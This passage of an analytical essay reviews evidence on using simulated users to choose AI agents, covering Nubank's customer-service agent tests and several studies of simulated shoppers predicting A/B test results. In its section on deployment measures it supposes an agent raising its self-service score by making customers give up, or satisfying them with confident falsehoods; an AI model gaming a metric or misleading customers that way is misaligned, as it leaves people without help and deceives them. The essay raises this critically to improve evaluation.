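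The simulation helped the team choose and improve one of five versions of Card Management. The judge found unnecessary transfers in 22.4% of simulated conversations with the first version and 16.0% with the fifth, whose prompt the team had revised using simulated examples. For the other three, the rate was between 28.8% and 34.0%. These percentages are consistent with 250 conversations per version, in which case the 6.4-point difference between the first and fifth could still be due to chance (p ≈ 0.07). Nubank could have isolated what the simulation added by comparing the first and fifth versions on real customers.

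The criterion penalises an agent for transferring a customer who didn't need a human, but not for keeping one who did, so an agent that never transferred anyone would get a perfect score. The large rise in satisfaction suggests that the fifth version didn't simply keep customers who needed a human.

The second test is a cleaner comparison because both arms had the same scope, but the simulation's prediction was less clear. The team ran 29 configurations through more than 16,000 simulated conversations. Qwen3.5 had lower failure rates than GPT-5.2, the model then in use, at gathering the right details from the customer (0.4% against 3.6%) and at completing the conversation (22.6% against 37.6%). The two models were about equal on whether a card replacement was valid. But Qwen3.5 failed to retrieve status information properly in 35.2% of conversations, compared with 2.4% for GPT-5.2.

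The team would have rejected Qwen3.5 if they had applied a strict rule against getting worse on any criterion. Instead, they chose it, improved its prompt to reduce the retrieval failures, and then tested it live. That version's success was due partly to the simulated scores and partly to the team's judgment about which failures mattered and could be fixed.

Both live tests also used versions that the team had selected, and the report gives no live results for versions that did badly in simulation, so readers can't tell how many good versions the team screened out. If all five versions of Card Management would have beaten Card Delivery, the first test would have succeeded whichever one did best in simulation. To measure how accurate the screening is, the bank would have to try some rejected versions on a small share of customers, which screening is meant to avoid.

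The strongest practical argument for simulation is its speed. A hundred simulated conversations took less than ten minutes. Card Management averaged 4.4 days per version (five versions in 22 days), compared with 21.2 days for the earlier Card Delivery project. However, Card Management started with Card Delivery's prompts and tools, so simulation probably doesn't explain all of the difference.

Two of the 16 authors work for Guardrails AI, which makes the simulator, and the others work for Nubank. They had an interest in a good result, although live outcomes are less open to interpretation than judged conversations. An independent team would still need to repeat the work at another company.

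### Predicting experiments in online shops

Two live tests are too few to show how often simulation picks the better version. Online shops run far more experiments, and several teams have checked whether simulated shoppers would have predicted the results.

In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Hut and Masoero (2026) used 67 past experiments that compared versions of marketing material at a large online shop. For each experiment, a language model played 1,000 of the customers who had taken part. It received each customer's profile and both versions of the material, such as two banners, and predicted whether the customer would click.

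Shopify, which hosts online shops, developed SimGym, a system that sends simulated shoppers to two versions of a shop in a real browser. It bases their tastes and habits on records of the shop's own visitors, then compares how often they add something to the cart in each version. *SimGym* (Castelo, Zanjani Foumani and colleagues, 2026) compared the system's predictions with what happened when 20 shops changed their visual theme. A second paper, also titled *SimGym* (Li, Malik and colleagues, 2026), used A/B tests of theme changes in 50 shops and let the simulated shoppers see the pages as images.

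*UserArena* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated shoppers against one live experiment that had compared two ways of ranking products on a large Asian shopping platform.

| Change tested | Live results | Direction predicted correctly | Accuracy on size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing material | 67 comparisons | 70% | Predicted effects much too large |
| Shop theme, first study | 20 shops, before and after | 69% | Correlation of 0.64 |
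| Shop theme, second study | 50 shops, A/B tests | 77% | Correlation of 0.55 |
| Product ranking | 1 A/B test | Correct | Best simulator recovered 71% of the effect |

### How good 70% is

Hut and Masoero show that the usefulness of a 70% success rate depends on how well a forecaster could do without knowing anything about the customers. Flipping a coin would be right half the time. Always predicting that the new material would do better would have been right 57% of the time, because most of the recorded effects were positive.

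There is also a limit at the other end. Most of the effects were small, so chance sometimes made the worse version look better. Hut and Masoero estimate that if the shop had run each experiment twice, the two runs would have agreed on the direction 69% of the time. If a single experiment finds the true direction with probability p, two runs agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.69,

which gives p ≈ 0.81. So even someone who knew every true effect would match the recorded results only about 81% of the time, assuming all the experiments were equally noisy.

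The useful range therefore runs from 57% to about 81%, and the simulator's 70% is near the middle. Hut and Masoero don't regard this as clear evidence that the simulator can predict an effect's direction, partly because it tended to predict positive effects. That tendency can't explain the whole result, since always predicting a positive effect would score only 57%. But the 13-point difference is only about twice the standard error of 6 points, so the evidence is weak.

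The simulator did worse on measures that take its confidence into account. One of these compares pᵢ, the probability that the new version is better according to the live test, with qᵢ, the same probability according to the simulation:

sign overlap = average of (1 − |pᵢ − qᵢ|).

The simulator scored 0.70, while answering "50%" every time would have scored 0.75. When the team converted the probabilities into decisions to launch, reject or call the result inconclusive, the simulated decision matched the real one 41% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. A company relying on these forecasts would often have launched or rejected something with unjustified confidence.

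The team could correct much of the error in the predicted size of the effects. They simulated a period before each experiment, when the customers' actual behaviour was known, and measured how much the simulator overestimated their activity. Applying that correction to 16 of the experiments reduced the squared error about 77-fold. Some of that improvement probably comes from shrinking every prediction towards zero, which reduces the error whenever the true effects are small but doesn't help a company decide which version is better.

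SimGym's 77% share of correct directions is more impressive, with a 95% confidence interval from 66% to 87%. When Li and colleagues removed the profiles of each shop's customers and gave the simulated shoppers only a product to look for and a guide to deciding whether to buy it, the share fell to 44% and the correlation to 0.02. This drop would be less likely if the simulator had just been lucky or biased towards one answer.

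Neither SimGym paper reports how often a fixed guess would have been right. If 65% of the 50 theme changes increased purchases, always predicting an increase would be right 65% of the time, close to the bottom of that interval. The shops also weren't a random sample. Li and colleagues chose ones with plenty of traffic and substantial visual changes, and Castelo and colleagues required a measurable difference in how often shoppers used the cart. Such changes are easier to predict than a new banner with a tiny effect, and a shop owner can't know in advance which kind they have.

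The first study's before-and-after comparison has another problem, because shoppers may behave differently in December than in October regardless of the theme. The team tried to exclude shops affected by seasons, promotions or price changes. The second study's A/B tests deal with this problem better.

Simulation results also vary from run to run. When Castelo and colleagues compared two runs with identical settings and 700 simulated shoppers per shop, the runs agreed on the direction of the change in about 73% of shops. A shop owner could therefore get a different recommendation by running the same simulation again.

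### Imitating shoppers and predicting an effect

UserArena also tests whether a simulator that imitates individual shoppers well can predict how they will respond to a change. The benchmark contains 64,729 recorded shopping sessions. Zhao and colleagues measured how well several simulators predicted a shopper's next action, then had each one play the same 10,000 users, half with each way of ranking products. For the live experiment, they report

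effect ratio = simulated change in click rate / real change in click rate.

A ratio of 1 means that the simulator reproduced the effect exactly. The best simulator, the team's own OPTD, scored 0.713. Customer-R1, an earlier simulator, predicted the type of a shopper's next action almost as well as OPTD (F1 scores of 0.41 and 0.42, on a scale from 0 to 1), but its effect ratio was only 0.191. Apparently, two simulators can predict what people do on a given page about equally well and still differ greatly in how they react when the page changes.

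General-purpose models erred in the opposite direction, reacting more strongly than real shoppers. The ratio was 1.576 for GPT-6-Sol and 2.154 for GPT-6-Luna. Hut and Masoero found the same tendency. One possible reason is that the models are asked to consider a banner, while most people scroll past it.

All the simulators got the direction of the effect right, although two predicted almost no effect. Because this is a single experiment, it can't show how often any of them would choose the better ranking. OPTD had also learned from the recorded sessions, so its result of 0.713 may not carry over to another shop.

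*Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (Bougie, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) presents ContextSim, a simulator that predicts how people will use a recommendation system. It gives each simulated person a daily schedule, with places, moods and budgets. In 55 past A/B tests on a food platform, its predictions followed the real results more closely than those of the other simulators the researchers tried. The Nubank study doesn't include this kind of evidence.

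The team then chose a recommendation system's settings in several ways and deployed each choice. Users viewed an average of 52.1% of recommended items with the original settings, 53.5% with settings chosen by a standard accuracy measure, and 58.9% with settings chosen by ContextSim. Average satisfaction was 3.82, 3.86 and 4.24, respectively. A company needs this kind of comparison between ways of choosing settings before it adopts simulation. But in the published account, the team doesn't explain how it assigned users to the settings, so other differences between the groups may have contributed to these results.

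Most of this evidence concerns how shoppers react to a changed page or ranking. Shoppers' clicks don't show whether an agent can find out what a user wants, carry it out and recover from misunderstandings. The shopping studies are more useful as examples of how to test predictions, because they compare many predictions with recorded results and, in the best case, with uninformed guesses.

### What deployment measures miss

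Nubank's outcomes come from real customers with their own problems, so they are better evidence than any simulated score. But they measure only indirectly whether the agent did what those customers wanted.

A customer who gives up may count towards the self-service rate. By the bank's definition, the customer has to have "completed the case", but Alcobaça and colleagues don't explain how the bank establishes this. If it treats a session as complete whenever the customer leaves without asking for a human, an agent can improve its rate by making people lose hope. The following figures, per 100 sessions, are invented:

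| Outcome | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent solves the problem | 70 | 70 |
| Customer gives up | 12 | 20 |
| Customer asks for a human | 18 | 10 |
| Self-service rate if giving up counts | 82% | 90% |

The new agent's rate is 8 points higher, although it hasn't solved any more problems. Eight more customers go without the help a human might have given them under the old agent.

The satisfaction survey is a partial check on whether customers gave up. In Nubank's first test, both the self-service rate and satisfaction rose, so mass abandonment is probably not the explanation. The second test is harder to interpret because the self-service rate rose by almost 9 points while satisfaction stayed about the same. Perhaps the agent solved more problems and customers were equally happy to get the answer from a machine, which would save the bank money and leave customers no worse off.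 Or more people may have given up while others appreciated the faster replies, since the slowest responses became about 25% quicker.

The survey can't settle this if the customers who gave up didn't answer it. For the first test, the team reports about 2,000 observations for satisfaction and 27,800 for self-service, which suggests that only about one session in 14 produced a survey answer. Customers who close the chat in frustration may be the least likely to respond.

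An agent can also score badly on either measure despite doing what the customer wanted. Someone who thinks their card has been stolen may want to speak to a person from the start. An agent that connects them immediately serves their intent but lowers the self-service rate, while one that persuades them to continue with the chat raises it. A customer may also give a low satisfaction score because of the bank's delivery times or rules, even if the agent explained them well.

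A bank could better judge whether an agent did what the customer wanted by checking what happens after the session. If the customer asks about the same card again three days later, the first session probably didn't solve the problem. If the customer requested a replacement card, the bank can check whether it arrived and was activated. These measures would also reveal cases where the customer left satisfied because the agent had confidently told them something false.

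### From a public benchmark to real users

None of the six studies in this section compares agents' scores on a public benchmark with outcomes for their users. Nubank tested its own agents in a simulation built around its own tools, so its results don't show that an agent with a higher τ-bench score would help more of the bank's customers. The shopping studies test whether simulated people predict what real people do, and don't include agents that act for a user.

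A direct test would randomly assign real users to a set of agents with published scores, then compare the agents' ranking by score with their ranking by user outcomes. It would need more than four agents, because a τ of 0.67 would arise by chance one time in six with four, as with Nubank's four versions, but less than 1% of the time with ten. The agents' benchmark scores would also have to differ. If they were all close to 99%, as Anthropic's best model's reportedly is on τ²-bench's telecom tasks, they couldn't predict which agent would do better in practice.

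For a personal agent that books travel or manages email, the outcomes could include how often users interrupt it, correct it or undo what it did. But a user may stop an agent because it misunderstood them or because they changed their mind, and a short question after each interruption or reversal would help to show which. A low number of undone actions can also be misleading, because an agent that asks permission for everything will have few actions to undo but will be tiresome to use.

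Such a study would also need a baseline, as in Hut and Masoero's work, because more capable models might score higher on almost any benchmark. Researchers would have to compare the test of intent with a test unrelated to users, such as one of mathematics. If the mathematics scores predicted users' outcomes equally well, a company choosing an agent would learn nothing extra from the test of intent.
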